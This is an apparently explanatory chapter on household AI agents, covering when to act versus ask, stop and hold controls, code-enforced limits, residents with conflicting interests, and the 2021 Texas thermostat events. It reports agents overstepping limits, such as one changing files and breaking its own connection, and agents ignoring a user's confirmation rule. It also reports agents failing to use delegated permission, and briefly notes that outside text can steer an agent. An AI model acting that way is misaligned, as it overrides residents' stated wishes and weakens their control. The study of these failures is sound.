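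Most participants wanted the system to act without asking when its confidence was high and to ask when it was low. They also considered how bad a mistake would be, an approach similar to the expected-utility rule. One wanted it to ask before turning on gas "or something dangerous", and another objected to having to walk across the room to switch off the wrong device. Asking could also help people prepare, as with one participant who said he could close the window if the system mentioned the air conditioner first.

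The participants' willingness to let the system act at 80 per cent doesn't carry over to the washing machine. The study covered a light, a fan, a television and an air conditioner, for which a mistake usually does little harm. Even so, some participants found it disrespectful when the system turned on the television without asking first.

The word "confidence" confused some participants. Many took it to mean probability or certainty, but one thought it predicted his own confidence in doing the action, and another understood it as a kind of urge. To one participant it suggested reluctance, like a secretary who does the work unwillingly. Another saw "20%" and wondered whether it meant the system was 80% sure. Nine people preferred numbers and seven preferred words such as "high", so neither format would suit everyone.

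Participants were most dissatisfied when the system was highly confident and wrong. They more readily forgave mistakes made with low confidence, but some attributed a correct action at 20 per cent confidence to luck. A single mistake doesn't show that an estimate of 80 per cent was too high, though these reactions are understandable.

Some participants tried to raise the system's confidence by changing their own behaviour. One stared at the light and then at its switch, hoping the camera would detect this. In a real home, such habits could make the agent's predictions look more accurate while creating more work for residents. Of the 11 people who mentioned how fast the system should learn, nine expected it to learn their routines within a week. Chiang and colleagues recommend that a new system ask permission while it is learning, and later check whether the household still wants to be asked.

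The study was designed to collect ideas, so it can't show how common each reaction is. Each participant was also alone with the system, so nobody else was there to disagree about the television.

### Gas leaks, dry soil and 30-second timers

In an emergency, doing nothing can be the most harmful option. If, for example, closing a window unnecessarily does 3 points of harm and leaving it open during a fire does 1,000, closing it is the better choice when the probability of a fire exceeds about 0.3 per cent.

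Henkel, Haesler and colleagues (2025), in *The House That Saves Me*, tested how much people want a house to do by itself when it detects a problem. They fitted a small building on a German university campus with motorised windows, a sliding door, lights, a fan and a speaker. Forty-eight participants, mostly students, each sorted coloured cubes there while the house issued four simulated warnings, about a gas leak, intense heat, a power problem and dry soil in a flowerpot. The researchers assigned each person to one of three levels of automation:

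- **Manual:** the house recommended actions, and the participant carried them out.
- **Timer:** the house announced its plan and acted after 30 seconds unless the participant pressed a button.
- **Immediate:** the house acted at once, and the participant could press a button to stop or, in most cases, undo the action.

Participants preferred more automation in dangerous situations than in everyday life. But 37 of the 48 did not want their homes to act completely autonomously, even during warnings.

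More automation did not always make people feel less in control. During the gas leak, the immediate group felt more in control than the timer group, but during the heat warning, the timer group felt more in control. This is probably because people agreed with closing the windows against gas, but many disagreed with opening the door and windows in the heat. In a follow-up study, one participant thought this would let hot air in, and another worried about burglars. People seem to feel in control when a house quickly does what they want, so the level of automation matters less when the action is plainly right.

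For the follow-up, Henkel and colleagues interviewed 16 people aged 19 to 67, four of whom had taken part in the first study. They asked each person to choose between a house that waits for consent and one that acts when a timer runs out unless someone objects. Five preferred consent, eight preferred the timer and three couldn't decide. One supporter of the timer pointed out that somebody lying unconscious in a fire can't consent. One of the undecided wondered what would happen if the person giving consent was his seven-year-old son.

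The laundry numbers can show when a timer is the better choice. Suppose the agent messages the woman that it will start the machine unless she objects, and she reads and answers a proportion r of its messages. Compared with waiting for her consent, the timer gains or loses:

(1 − r) × (50p − 40)

The first part is the chance that she doesn't answer, and the second is the value of acting without asking. A timer is therefore better than waiting for consent only when p is above 0.8, the same threshold above which acting beats doing nothing. If p is 0.9 and she answers half her messages, the timer is worth 5 points and waiting is worth 2.5. If p is 0.7, the timer is worth −1 and waiting is worth 1.5. The timer gives her a chance to object, but her silence still isn't evidence that she agrees.

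The interviewees also chose how long the house should wait before acting. In a suspected fire, the median was 7.5 seconds for closing windows and two minutes for setting off sprinklers. It was one minute for switching on air conditioning in poor air and 24 hours for buying a new air filter. Several of these choices fit the expected-utility rule, since people allowed less time when delay was dangerous and more when a mistake would be expensive. People disagreed about sprinklers, which involve both risks. Some wanted them on immediately, while others would wait up to 15 minutes to avoid water damage.

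They also disagreed about what an empty house should do. One person wanted the house to ask whenever she was in, but to act without consent if she was out and the danger was urgent. Another thought certain actions should be off limits while she was away. The first position makes sense for a gas valve and the second for a front door.

Everyone in the first study knew the dangers were not real, and the timer lengths in the second came from answers to a questionnaire. Someone who smells smoke may have less patience with a countdown. The studies are more useful for comparing actions than for setting a timer to exactly 7.5 seconds.

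### Do language models know when to ask?

A language-model agent can choose between acting and asking without using Horvitz's rule, and without anyone setting a value for a mistake such as a ruined jumper. Three tests from 2026 show some ways this can go wrong.

*SMH-Bench* gave 13 models 1,100 tasks in simulated homes. Of these, 150 were deliberately ambiguous, such as a complaint that "the dining room feels like a steamer", and the model had to find a suitable action or ask for clarification. In one setup, every model received a summary of the home and answered in a single pass. In the other, every model could look up the state of rooms and devices before deciding.

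Twelve of the 13 models did better on ambiguous requests when they could look things up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 61.3 to 91.3 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 72.7 to 92.0. The researchers analysed one model's failures and found that it often chose wrongly between acting and asking when it had to answer in a single pass. They concluded that models without feedback from lookups tend to act on too little information.

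An agent should therefore check whether it can find the answer in the home before it asks a person. Reading the washing machine's dial takes almost no effort and would have revealed the 60-degree programme. The dial can't show whether she wants the wash, though, so the agent still has to ask her some questions.

Looking things up helped with some tasks but not with setting up automations, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 70.7 to 64.0 per cent and GPT-5.4's from 65.3 to 49.3. Failures on these tasks matter because an automation can keep producing unrequested actions long after the conversation ends. The test counts every failure equally, so a needless question about a lamp lowers the score as much as a dangerous command. Each task begins with something a person says, so the results don't show how often a model would act well when no one is home.

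*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents respect the amount of freedom a person has given them. Its test, Proactivity-Gym, has ten simulated scenarios, each lasting seven to ten days, in areas such as travel, shopping and health. An agent can prepare work without presenting it, suggest an action for approval, or carry it out. Of the three simulated users, one mostly wants to approve changes, another allows preparation within a task, and the third delegates specified actions.

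The researchers tested nine models with different harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools and memory, for a total of 23 combinations. Claude Opus 5 did best, but chose the level of intervention the user wanted in only about 52 per cent of tasks. The other models ranged from 39 to 51 per cent.

Many of the mistakes were failures to act. Across all the models, the agents made no valid attempt at 77 per cent of the tasks the user had delegated. For Claude Opus 5 the figure was 46 per cent. An agent that fails in this way would make the woman approve every load of washing after she had told it not to ask.

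This is a different problem from the haste in *SMH-Bench*, although the two look like opposites. A model can act too quickly on a vague request and still fail to use permission that someone gave it two days earlier. Making models generally bolder or more cautious can't fix either problem.

More reasoning improved the model's work but barely improved its judgement of how much to intervene. When the researchers raised GPT-5.6 Sol from no reasoning to its highest setting, its work-quality score rose from 50.0 to 58.9 out of 100, but its agreement with users about the level of intervention rose only from about 51 to 54 per cent. The main tests had reasoning switched off, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the exact scores are dated.

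Oh and colleagues also asked 30 people, all familiar with language models, to read logs of an agent's work over a simulated week. In one log, the user had told the agent to get confirmation before adding anything to a calendar. The agent asked the first time but later added a suitable study session without asking. Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent stopped respecting such a preference, even though its work was correct, and rose by only 1.27 when the agent began respecting the preference again.

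The laundry calculation leaves out this loss. It gives a wanted wash the full 10 points, whether or not the woman had told the agent to ask first. If she had, and if ignoring her loses more than the 2 points lost by asking, then asking is better even when the agent is certain she wants the wash. A rule she has stated should therefore override the threshold.

Participants also liked help that waited for a better time. Only 27 per cent of their choices favoured correct work that competed with what the user was doing, but 98 per cent favoured work done while the user was inactive, even if it needed correcting the next day. This approach suits a draft report better than a load of washing, because a mistake in the wash can't be corrected the next day.

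### When people react to the agent

An agent that looks helpful in recorded data may be a nuisance in a home, because people respond to what it does. Patel and Chernova (*Robots That Take Initiative*, 2026) studied this with simulated household robots that move objects without being asked, for example by putting out a cereal bowl before breakfast. Patel and Chernova measure a robot's value by comparing the day with how it would have gone without the robot. The robot gets credit for work it saves and loses credit if someone has to put the bowl back.

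Researchers had previously tested such robots against fixed records of what people did. Two existing methods scored 0.634 and 0.677. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the robot's actions that were right with the share of useful actions it found. Patel and Chernova then tested the same methods with a person simulated by a language model, who could accept the robot's action, undo it or move the object elsewhere. The scores fell to 0.216 and 0.002, because each mistake changed the state of the home and led to further mistakes.

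They also let a small language model, GPT-4o mini, choose the robot's actions directly. With the simulated person who responded to the robot, this added a net 174.5 actions for every 100 the person would have done alone. With a simpler simulated person who didn't deliberately respond to the robot, the same model saved 19.5 per cent of the work. Much of the result therefore depends on how the simulated person reacts, and GPT-4o mini is far weaker than the models of late 2026.

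GAP, the researchers' own method, saved 17.7 per cent of the work in the harder test. It groups past actions into goals such as making breakfast, predicts which goal comes next, and acts only when its confidence passes a threshold. It also learns how early to act and how often the person accepts each kind of help. If someone undoes an action, GAP avoids repeating it for a while that day.

A laundry agent could copy this last feature easily. If the woman cancels a wash at 14:12, the agent should not start another at 14:30 because electricity is still cheap. It should also keep the cancelled wash in its training data. When Patel and Chernova removed rejected actions from the robot's training data, the robot performed worse.

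Their scoring weights nearly all actions equally, which is reasonable for moving bowls and cups. If undoing a mistake takes about as much effort as a correct action saves, acting breaks even at a 0.5 probability of being correct. Starting the washing machine breaks even at 0.8 and is justified without asking only at 0.95, so an agent that learned its threshold from moving bowls would start the laundry far too readily.

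## How can people stop, reverse or prevent an action?

An agent that starts the washing machine only when it calculates at least a 95 per cent chance that a wash is wanted may still run one unwanted wash in twenty. Somebody then has to notice the action, reach a control, halt the action, restore the earlier state and prevent a repeat. The table shows these five steps for the woman in two cases, one in which she gets a message on her phone just after the wash starts and one in which she doesn't.

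| Step | A message reaches her at 14:12 | She finds out at 18:30 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | She reads that a wash has started | She opens the machine |
| Reach a control | She needs her phone, a signal and an app that can operate the machine | The buttons are in front of her |
| Halt | The machine has to stop and drain | The wash ended at 15:50 |
| Restore | She dries a wet jumper, probably unharmed | Nothing unshrinks the jumper |
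| Prevent a repeat | She changes the rule or sets a hold | The same |

Stopping a device partway through an action can create new problems. Cutting the power to a lamp just turns it off, but a washing machine that loses power mid-cycle is left with warm water in the drum, soaked clothes and usually a locked door. A garage door that stops halfway leaves the house open. Designers therefore have to decide what "stop" means for each device, and for a washing machine it should include draining.

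### What can be undone

Some actions are reversible. For example, someone can switch off a lamp that comes on by mistake. Other actions can only be compensated for. If the home runs a wash by mistake and ruins a jumper, nobody can return the electricity it used, but somebody can pay for it and, if the jumper came from a shop, for a replacement. If the owner's late grandmother knitted the jumper, the loss is irreversible, because no command or payment can make up for it.

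So the same command can have all three kinds of result. Relocking a front door takes a second, but it doesn't bring back what a thief took while the door was open. The wash also becomes harder to reverse as it runs. At 14:12 the water is still cold, and stopping leaves her with some wet clothes. Half an hour later, stopping may not save the wool.

Even when an action is reversible, such as a change to the heating, the software must store the earlier setting and check whether anyone has adjusted the thermostat since before it undoes the change. If the agent lowered the target from 21 to 18 degrees and the woman's partner then chose 20, an undo button that restores 21 would cancel his choice as well as the agent's.

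### Why the machine starts again

Suppose the laundry agent runs the machine whenever the drum is full, electricity is cheap and nobody is home, and checks those conditions every five minutes. The woman stops the wash from her phone at 14:12. Stopping it changes none of those conditions, so the agent starts the machine again at its next check, at 14:15.

If a rule instead runs only at the moment electricity becomes cheap, the machine stays off for the rest of that afternoon and starts again the next day. An agent that passes fresh readings to a language model every fifteen minutes may also repeat the command, unless the readings show that she cancelled it.

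People can tire of correcting a smart home. MavHome, an experimental American smart home, adapted to its occupants' routines. A new resident led a less regular life than the previous occupants and often had visitors late at night, but the home kept turning off the lights every evening. The resident later described learning to live in the dark because correcting the system was too much bother.

A hold solves the problem by turning her objection into a condition the software has to check. The hold has to override the start rule, and it needs an end. This can be a time, such as "off until 16:00" for this afternoon, or an event, such as "off until someone empties the drum" for this load. People easily forget a hold that has no end, and the agent then appears broken. A hold for one afternoon might also have suited the Arizona man who turned off his Nest's Auto-Away feature and later cooled an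 empty home all day.

Pressing stop should automatically set a short hold, because people may not know that holds are available. The software can't tell whether the person means "not this load", "not today" or "never", but it can offer those three choices on the next screen. It should also show other residents that a hold is in force and who set it. A hold controls what the agent may do, whereas exception flagging only keeps an unusual event out of what the agent learns.

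### Announcing an action and waiting

Preventing an action is easier than reversing it. Jo Vermeulen, a computer scientist who studied intelligibility and control at Hasselt University in Belgium, worked on ways to help people prevent unwanted actions. One was feedforward, which shows people what pressing a button, for example, will achieve before they press it. Bellotti and Edwards had treated feedforward as a kind of feedback. Vermeulen distinguished it from feedback, which shows afterwards what the press did, and from perceived affordance, the designers' term for the way a button's look suggests that it can be pressed.

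In the laundry example, the word "Stop" on a phone screen makes the action clear but not its result. Better feedforward would be "Stops the wash and drains the drum. The agent may start it again at 14:15." Feedforward can also change as a person acts, so after she taps the button, the screen could show what each kind of hold would do.

Vermeulen and colleagues built the Feedforward Torch from a smartphone and a small projector. When a person points it at a light switch or a complicated appliance, it projects a picture of what the control will do. Animations were particularly useful when the effect came later or happened out of sight, as with a switch for the lights upstairs. An unrequested wash is also delayed and out of sight. But a person has to think to use the torch, and the woman had no reason to point it at her washing machine before she went out.

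Vermeulen's slow-motion feedback doesn't depend on her curiosity. The system shows what it is about to do and deliberately takes longer to do it. If information appears at time tₓ and the action would normally be complete at t₁, the person has t₁ − tₓ to notice and object. Delaying completion to t₂ gives them:

time to intervene = t₂ − tₓ

If the lights brighten gradually when someone gets home late, that person has time to cancel them at the switch before they wake somebody asleep on the sofa.

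The formula also shows that delaying an action may add little time to prevent it. If the agent announces at 14:05 that it will start the wash at 14:10, the woman has five minutes to stop it from starting. The wash takes 100 minutes and cheap electricity ends at 16:00, so the agent can delay the start until 14:20 at most without running past the cheap period, which gives her 15 minutes. An earlier message, sent at 12:50 before she leaves, would give her 80 minutes even with the 14:10 start. A delay still helps only if she reads the message, and whether the agent should instead wait for her consent depends on the probabilities and harms in its decision.

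Vermeulen and colleagues combined slow-motion feedback with a cancel command in a prototype, the Visible Computer. Projectors drew animated lines across a room from the sensor that had detected something, through the system's action, to the device it affected. Anyone could say "cancel" to reverse the action. Five people from the researchers' own laboratory tried the prototype. In one task, playing a film turned off the lights, and the participants had to find a way to turn them back on.

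Four of the five participants correctly explained the room's behaviour in all three tasks, yet several had trouble using the cancel command. The icon was unclear, and some participants weren't used to talking to a computer. Speech recognition wasn't at fault, because a researcher was secretly doing the listening. The trial is a reminder that people can understand an action and still fail to stop it, but with only five colleagues in a laboratory, it can't show how well the design would work in a home.

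### Which control do people reach for?

Zaidi and colleagues studied how residents move between a device's own buttons, its maker's app and a central system, and what they do when something fails. They surveyed people who each owned at least four smart devices, then held follow-up interviews between September 2023 and March 2024.

Central control became more common as people acquired more devices, because it saved them from switching between apps. When something went wrong, they often moved away from central control, perhaps going from the central app to the maker's app for more detail, and finally to the device itself. One interviewee checked the app to make sure the heating had come on "rather than just trust it". Another's last resort was to "switch it off and back on again".

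Restarting was also the most common remedy in the survey. Sixty-five per cent of respondents had had at least one device fail to work as intended. Half described restarting the device when troubleshooting, 36 per cent restarted or reconnected their internet connection, and 12 per cent contacted technical support.

Restarting can help when a device has frozen or lost its connection. Connection failures were the most common fault in the survey (33 per cent), ahead of misinterpreted voice commands (23 per cent) and wrongly performed tasks (21 per cent). But a restart does not change a rule that is working as written. The woman could unplug her washing machine, plug it in again and still have another unwanted wash the next afternoon. If she restarted the computer that runs Home Assistant, she might also erase the trace that would have shown why the first wash started.

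To prevent a repeat, people often have to find a setting in a particular app, and the interviews suggest that this can be difficult. One person had to relearn how to set up a routine every time and used routines in only one room. Another couldn't share control of the routines in a manufacturer's app because it tied the routines to a single account. If the woman's partner wrote the laundry rule in an app like that, she could stop the machine by hand every day but couldn't change the rule.

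Zaidi and colleagues recommend that a central app show when it can't reach a setting and link directly to the screen that can. They also recommend that it suggest local control when a device is offline and show who carried out each action. The proposals are sensible, but the study didn't test them. It relied on participants' memories, included only one person per household, and probably attracted people who were comfortable with technology. A guest or a child would have fewer controls to move between.

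### When the bed stopped listening

In October 2025, some owners of internet-connected beds lost most of their controls at once. Eight Sleep sells the Pod, a mattress cover that heats and cools each side of a bed, and an adjustable base that raises the sleeper's head. The company's Autopilot software changes the temperature and elevation during the night. Much of this depended on Amazon's cloud-computing service, AWS.

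The outage began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October and ended at 2:20 p.m. the next day, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. It started when one program in an automated system for maintaining internet addresses ran unusually late and applied an old plan over a newer one. Another program then deleted the old plan as out of date, which removed every address for a major database service. The automation couldn't repair the damage, so engineers had to fix it by hand. They restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but problems in other services that relied on the database lasted into the afternoon.

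Eight Sleep customers reported losing control of their smart beds during an AWS outage. Gizmodo's *The AWS Outage Borked People’s Pricey ‘Smartbeds’* quotes one who wrote that the bed was heating and "I can't turn [it] down or off". Others had beds stuck in an inclined position. BNN Bloomberg's *Smart bed company reveals new outage mode after AWS crash* (2025) quotes a user whose girlfriend's side had set itself to 110°F (43°C) and wouldn't cool down, and another who couldn't change the morning alarm. Eight Sleep's chief executive, Matteo Franceschetti, apologised and confirmed that the outage had affected some users.

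The accounts differ about what went wrong. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1243* says the beds were reportedly stuck at their earlier settings, but one customer said hers kept turning on and off at random until she unplugged it. These are mostly social media posts, so they can't establish how many beds failed or whether any bed chose a new temperature by itself. They do show people who noticed the problem immediately, while lying on the bed, but had no working control except the plug. Unplugging would stop the heat but wouldn't lower a raised bed.

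The company soon released a fallback that connects the phone app directly to the bed over Bluetooth. Eight Sleep's *Making the Pod outage-proof* explains that owners can then turn the bed on or off, set the temperature, flatten the base and dismiss a ringing alarm. In this mode they can't create or edit alarms, Autopilot stops, and the bed no longer turns on automatically at bedtime. It seems right for the software to stop making adjustments and leave them to the person when it can't detect what the sleeper is doing.

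The fallback mode is meant to come on automatically when a bed loses Wi-Fi for five minutes, but in a cloud outage the company's staff have to enable it. Either way, the user needs a phone with the app. One customer quoted by Gizmodo had asked for something simpler, physical buttons that could dismiss the alarm and change the temperature offline. Local control was not new in this market. Sleep Number, another maker of adjustable beds, tells customers that they can operate a bed over Bluetooth without Wi-Fi from within about eight feet.

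A button on the device lets anyone in the room stop it, including a guest with no account. Someone who is out when their washing machine starts needs to stop it remotely, which an outage can prevent. An agent should therefore at least check that it can reach the person's phone before it starts something they may want to stop. The connection could still fail afterwards, which is another reason to bar agents from starting some devices in an empty house.

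### Limits in code and limits in instructions

Suppose a resident decides that the agent must never start the washing machine while she is out. If the agent uses a language model, she can add this rule to the model's instructions, the text it receives along with the readings from the home. Or a programmer can put ordinary software between the model and the machine to discard any start command the model issues while she is out.

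The model will usually follow the sentence, but if it misreads the instruction or gives more weight to the cheap electricity, nothing else prevents the wash. The check keeps the machine off even if the model produces the wrong command.

For *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) inspected the code and instructions of twelve open-source projects, mostly AI companions and assistants that keep memories, wake on a timer and contact people without being asked. The code of one assistant, Sentient, holds back notifications during quiet hours. Another assistant, GAIA, instructs its model not to repeat an offer that the user has declined, so the refusal lasts only as long as the model follows the instruction.

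What an agent does by default also matters. In dylan-heartbeat, an add-on for companions, the model must produce a specific marker to stay silent, and the program sends anything else the model writes, including a garbled answer, to the user's phone. The equivalent in a home would be an agent that starts the washing machine unless the model explicitly declines. It would be much safer to require a valid start command and do nothing otherwise.

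A user can't tell these designs apart by talking to the agent. If the laundry agent replies "I won't do that again", the woman doesn't know whether it has stored a rule, added a note to its memory or just produced a polite sentence. The settings screen should therefore show which of her limits the software enforces.

Feng and colleagues also interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own companions. After one found that her agent had changed files on her computer and broken its own messaging connection, she restricted it to reading files. Another required confirmation before her agent spent money. The researchers observe that enforced limits tended to follow breakdowns, and they recommend that developers supply confirmations, read-only modes and stored refusals from the start.

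The study has limits as evidence about homes. The researchers read the code but didn't run it, so they can't report how often a model failed to follow an instruction. They also didn't verify the interviewees' accounts. Most of the actions were messages, which are easier to put right than a hot wash. But the distinction between code and instructions applies whatever the agent operates.

Checks written in code also have weaknesses. A check that applies when the house is empty depends on the software correctly detecting that it is empty. A complete ban on the agent operating the washing machine avoids this problem but also rules out every useful wash it could run. The check must also cover every way the agent can start the machine. If the agent may write automations, it could create one that starts the wash later and bypasses the check, and a machine left switched on at its dial might start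 when the agent turns on a smart plug.

Instructions to a language model can express conditions that code can't easily test. The model can interpret "Don't wash anything delicate", but no sensor in the washing machine can identify wool. A programmer could enforce a cruder limit, such as no unrequested wash above 30 degrees, which would at least have prevented the jumper from being washed at 60. It makes sense to use instructions for preferences and code to prevent anything that the household couldn't reverse.

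The agent can also act on text from outsiders, such as an email or web page it reads. A list of permitted devices, enforced in code, limits what the agent can control regardless of what the model has read. Amazon's Hunches has a simple version of such a list, with separate switches for lights, plugs and groups of devices. It is safer to leave a new appliance off the list until someone in the household adds it.

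## Whom does the agent serve, and who answers for what it does?

A list of permitted devices reflects the wishes of whoever wrote it. If the woman's partner put the washing machine on the list, the agent can stay within his limits and still ruin her clothes. The company that supplies the agent may also want to move the household's electricity use to hours that suit the company.

In *Breaching the future* (2019), Nilsson, Crabtree and colleagues studied what people expect of a home in this position. They held two workshops with 32 people, 20 university staff and 12 visitors to a technology festival. The participants saw slides about a man called Donald, whose house controls the temperature, restocks the fridge, manages electricity and monitors his health. In the utopian version, everything works quietly in the background. In the dystopian version, windows open for no apparent reason, unwanted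 groceries arrive, lights go off while he is using them, and the house sends his old car away for recycling.

The stories were deliberately absurd because people can rarely list the unspoken rules of everyday life, but they notice when something breaks one. At first, participants dismissed Donald's troubles as temporary technical faults. They began to object when they imagined the same technology in their own homes.

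### Understandable but unacceptable

Nilsson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of accountability. Computational accountability means that people can understand the system's behaviour, which is close to intelligibility. Social accountability means that the behaviour is also appropriate in this home, at this moment, for these people. Both concern the system, whereas the 2001 framework's formal definition of accountability concerned what users owe one another.

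Participants wanted to know, before or during an action, what the house was doing, why, and on whose behalf. When they discussed Donald's car, one asked whether the advice to replace it came from a company Donald paid to look after it or from one that wanted to sell cars. They did not want the system's inner workings explained, and one pointed out that hardly anyone knows what goes on inside a gas boiler.

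An explanation can be accurate and still leave out whose interest an action serves. Suppose the laundry agent reports that it started the wash because electricity was cheap until 16:00. If its supplier also earns a fee for every wash the agent moves to the afternoon, the woman would want to know that too.

Even a complete explanation may not make an action acceptable. For example, an agent might open a bedroom window because the room is at 27 degrees and the air outside is cooler. One participant said people wouldn't like windows opening while they were out, however hot it was. Others mentioned traffic noise and bees. A clearer account of the temperatures would not answer these objections, because nobody disputed the temperatures. Similarly, the woman with the shrunken jumper could follow every step of the agent's reasoning and still think nobody should wash her clothes without asking.

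Many of the participants were designers, IT professionals or researchers, and they discussed invented stories. Nilsson and colleagues argue that the small sample matters little because any competent adult shares these background expectations. That is plausible for keeping windows shut in an empty house, but less so for how warm a living room should be, since people in the same household often disagree about it.

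### Residents who want different things

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, point out that developers mostly train language models to serve one user at a time. An agent in a shared home has several principals, meaning people on whose behalf it acts. The researchers write its task as choosing, from the permitted actions, the action *a* with the highest total:

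w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + …

Here U₁ is the value of the action to the first person, and w₁ is the weight given to that person's interests. Fixed rules determine which actions are permitted. One rule might forbid the agent to reveal one resident's private information to another.

One of the two residents wants 19 degrees and the other wants 22. If each person's discomfort grows with the square of the distance from their preferred temperature, equal weights give 20.5 degrees, and doubling the weight of the person who wants 19 gives 20. But if discomfort grows in direct proportion to the distance, doubling that weight gives 19, and the other person's preference has no effect. The result depends on the weights and on how the designer measures discomfort, and sensors can't supply either. In the researchers' formula, the weights come from outside the model.

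Yang and colleagues tested 26 models in simulated workplaces. In one test, every user had an authority level from 1 to 10, and the model had to follow the higher-ranking person when instructions conflicted, such as when a chief executive wanted to halt a project and an engineer wanted to continue it. Even leading models often failed to prioritize consistently, and they increasingly revealed private information as conversations got longer.

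These models had a ranking to follow, but most households don't have one. An obvious substitute, such as ranking people by their share of the rent, would give the highest earner control over everyone's comfort. The results therefore show that models can struggle to apply a clear rule about whom to obey, but not whether they could find a fair arrangement for a family.

Some disagreements also can't be settled by compromise. Two people who disagree about the heating can agree on 20.5 degrees, but there is no halfway option when they disagree about whether to wash a jumper. It makes more sense to apply a fixed rule based on ownership, so that the agent needs the woman's permission to wash her clothes, however much her partner wants the machine empty.

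Needs may also deserve more weight than preferences. *Plural Voices, Single Agent* (Chandra and Navneet, 2025) proposes one agent that mediates between residents, such as a child who likes bright lights and a neurodivergent person who needs dim ones. The idea is sensible, but the paper's evidence for it is hard to use because the abstract and introduction report different fairness scores for the system.

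### Children and guests

One participant in Nilsson and colleagues' workshops imagined five-year-olds at home alone, ordering chocolate and popcorn through a voice assistant. Another said the house should know who would pay. The assistant in this story interprets the request correctly, but the children aren't entitled to make it.

A household could give more people permission to stop things than to start them. A child could ruin a load of clothes by starting the washing machine but would cause little trouble by stopping it. The same arrangement would suit guests, who have no account with the agent and have not agreed to its rules. Stopping things can also do harm, though, so a child should not be able to turn off the heating in a house where someone is ill.

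Tenants can also have little say. In one workshop, when a participant thought the stories unrealistic, another pointed out that social housing landlords can put solar panels on a roof without asking the tenants. A landlord could presumably install a heating agent in the same way, and the landlord who paid for it would then have different interests from the tenant who lived with it.

### The Texas thermostats

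Companies can have their own interests in a home. Workshop participants imagined a house that orders a spare part for a broken washing machine from a brand whose parts wear out quickly. The explanation that the old part had failed would be true, but the choice of brand would benefit the manufacturer.

A conflict of this kind arose in Texas in June 2021. During hot weather, the state's grid operator asked residents to save electricity by setting their thermostats to 78°F (26°C). In some homes, the thermostat setting changed by itself.

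KSDK's *'Woke up sweating'* describes a family in Deer Park, near Houston. The mother and her daughters, one three months old, took an afternoon nap and woke up sweating in a house that had reached 78°F. Soon afterwards, the mother got an alert on her phone, and the family learned that somebody had changed the thermostat remotely for a three-hour "energy saving event". The thermostat had come with a home security package a few years earlier.

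According to KPRC 2's *Local residents say smart thermostats were controlled remotely* (2021), another resident, in Galveston, investigated why her family's house was so hot and found an activity log showing that the utility company had started a saving event. She now knew the cause, but she found it unacceptable and left the programme.

The programme was Smart Savers Texas, run by a company called EnergyHub. Members let the company raise their thermostat settings by up to 4°F (about 2°C) when demand for electricity was high. In return, they got an entry in a draw for $5,000 towards their energy bills for each of these events. They could opt out of a single event or leave the programme.

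The television host Tucker Carlson told viewers that power companies had done this without people's permission. Mulder (2021), in *Tucker Carlson distorts Texas' smart thermostat energy conservation programs*, checked the claim for PolitiFact and rated it false. Customers had to accept an offer in an app, and EnergyHub said it then emailed them about their application. A critic of the programmes who had appeared on Carlson's show agreed that people had to give permission, but said many don't read the small print.

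Mulder's article is good evidence against the general claim, but it does not settle what happened in Deer Park, because Mulder could not establish why that family didn't know their thermostat was in the programme. FOX 4's *Some smart thermostats adjusted remotely during ERCOT's call for conservation* told viewers that "while you might not remember, you gave permission". But the person who accepted an offer on a phone may not have been the one napping with a baby.

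The Deer Park family's three-hour event was probably a test. The utility CenterPoint told KPRC 2 that it had run one the same day, Wednesday 16 June, from 2 p.m. to 5 p.m., as it does twice a year, although the reports don't connect the two. If so, the house got hot while the company was checking that it could reduce demand, a purpose that the label "energy saving event" describes poorly.

Such programmes can still serve the public. According to Mulder, a San Antonio utility with a similar scheme could save 128 megawatts by adjusting 150,000 thermostats, or about 0.85 kilowatts per home. Together, these reductions can replace a small power station on a hot day, when a power cut would leave everyone without air conditioning. An agent may therefore reasonably act for people outside the home, provided the residents know and can refuse.

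The San Antonio utility notifies people before its events, but in Deer Park the alert came after the house had warmed up. EnergyHub's present scheme also lets people opt out of adjustments at any time (*Power Savers Texas FAQ*), but this helps only someone who is awake and knows an adjustment is happening.

### When people blame themselves

*Tariff Agent* (Alan, Costanza and colleagues, 2015) reports two British field studies of software that chose a household's electricity tariff. Ten people used it for 14 days and 12 others used a revised version for 42 days, each in a different household. The tariffs were invented, but a monitor measured each home's actual electricity use. In the longer study, a bad choice cost participants money. They started with £80, the researchers deducted each day's cost under the chosen tariff, and participants kept the rest as a shopping voucher, worth £43.30 on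 average.

They could choose between three levels of autonomy and change the level whenever they liked:

- **Suggestion only:** the agent recommended a tariff by text message, and the person decided.
- **Semi-autonomous:** the agent switched tariffs and told the person.
- **Fully autonomous:** the agent switched tariffs without telling anyone.

Nobody in either study chose full autonomy. Five of the ten people in the shorter study and four of the twelve in the longer one tried the semi-autonomous setting. The rest stayed with suggestions, which were the default.

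The agent predicted that each day's electricity use would match the previous day's. This was easy to understand but often wrong, for instance when someone did laundry. People could correct the prediction if they expected an unusual day. In the longer study, the agent correctly predicted the best tariff 65 per cent of the time on average.

When the researchers asked about the mistakes, participants mostly blamed themselves. One said the mistake was hers because she hadn't told the system her plans. Another said, "I think it was always my fault", and had begun to trust the machine more than himself. Alan and colleagues conclude that people feel in control, and therefore responsible, when they can adjust an agent's autonomy. They contrast this with earlier work in which people saw delegation as a way to shift blame onto the software.

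The studies support this conclusion only weakly. Every participant could adjust the agent's autonomy, so there was no comparison group without this control. Most people in the longer study also kept the setting in which they made the final choice, so we would expect them to feel responsible for it. The losses were small, and a university ran the system. Many participants said they would prefer the government or an independent organisation to own such an agent, which suggests that they might have been less forgiving of an energy company.

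People may also accept blame they don't deserve. A participant who said it was always his fault took too much of the blame, because the researchers had chosen a crude method of prediction and, in the first study, had deliberately designed the agent to make some mistakes.

### When people blame the machine

In *Accountability-Aware Design of Voice User Interfaces for Home Appliances* (2021), Kianzad, Kim and colleagues studied blame in a case close to the laundry example. Fifteen people watched videos of a voice-controlled washing machine that failed to clean muddy clothes or a wine-stained sweater, and the researchers then interviewed eight of them. They call what they measured "accountability", but they asked who was to blame for the failure, which is a question about responsibility.

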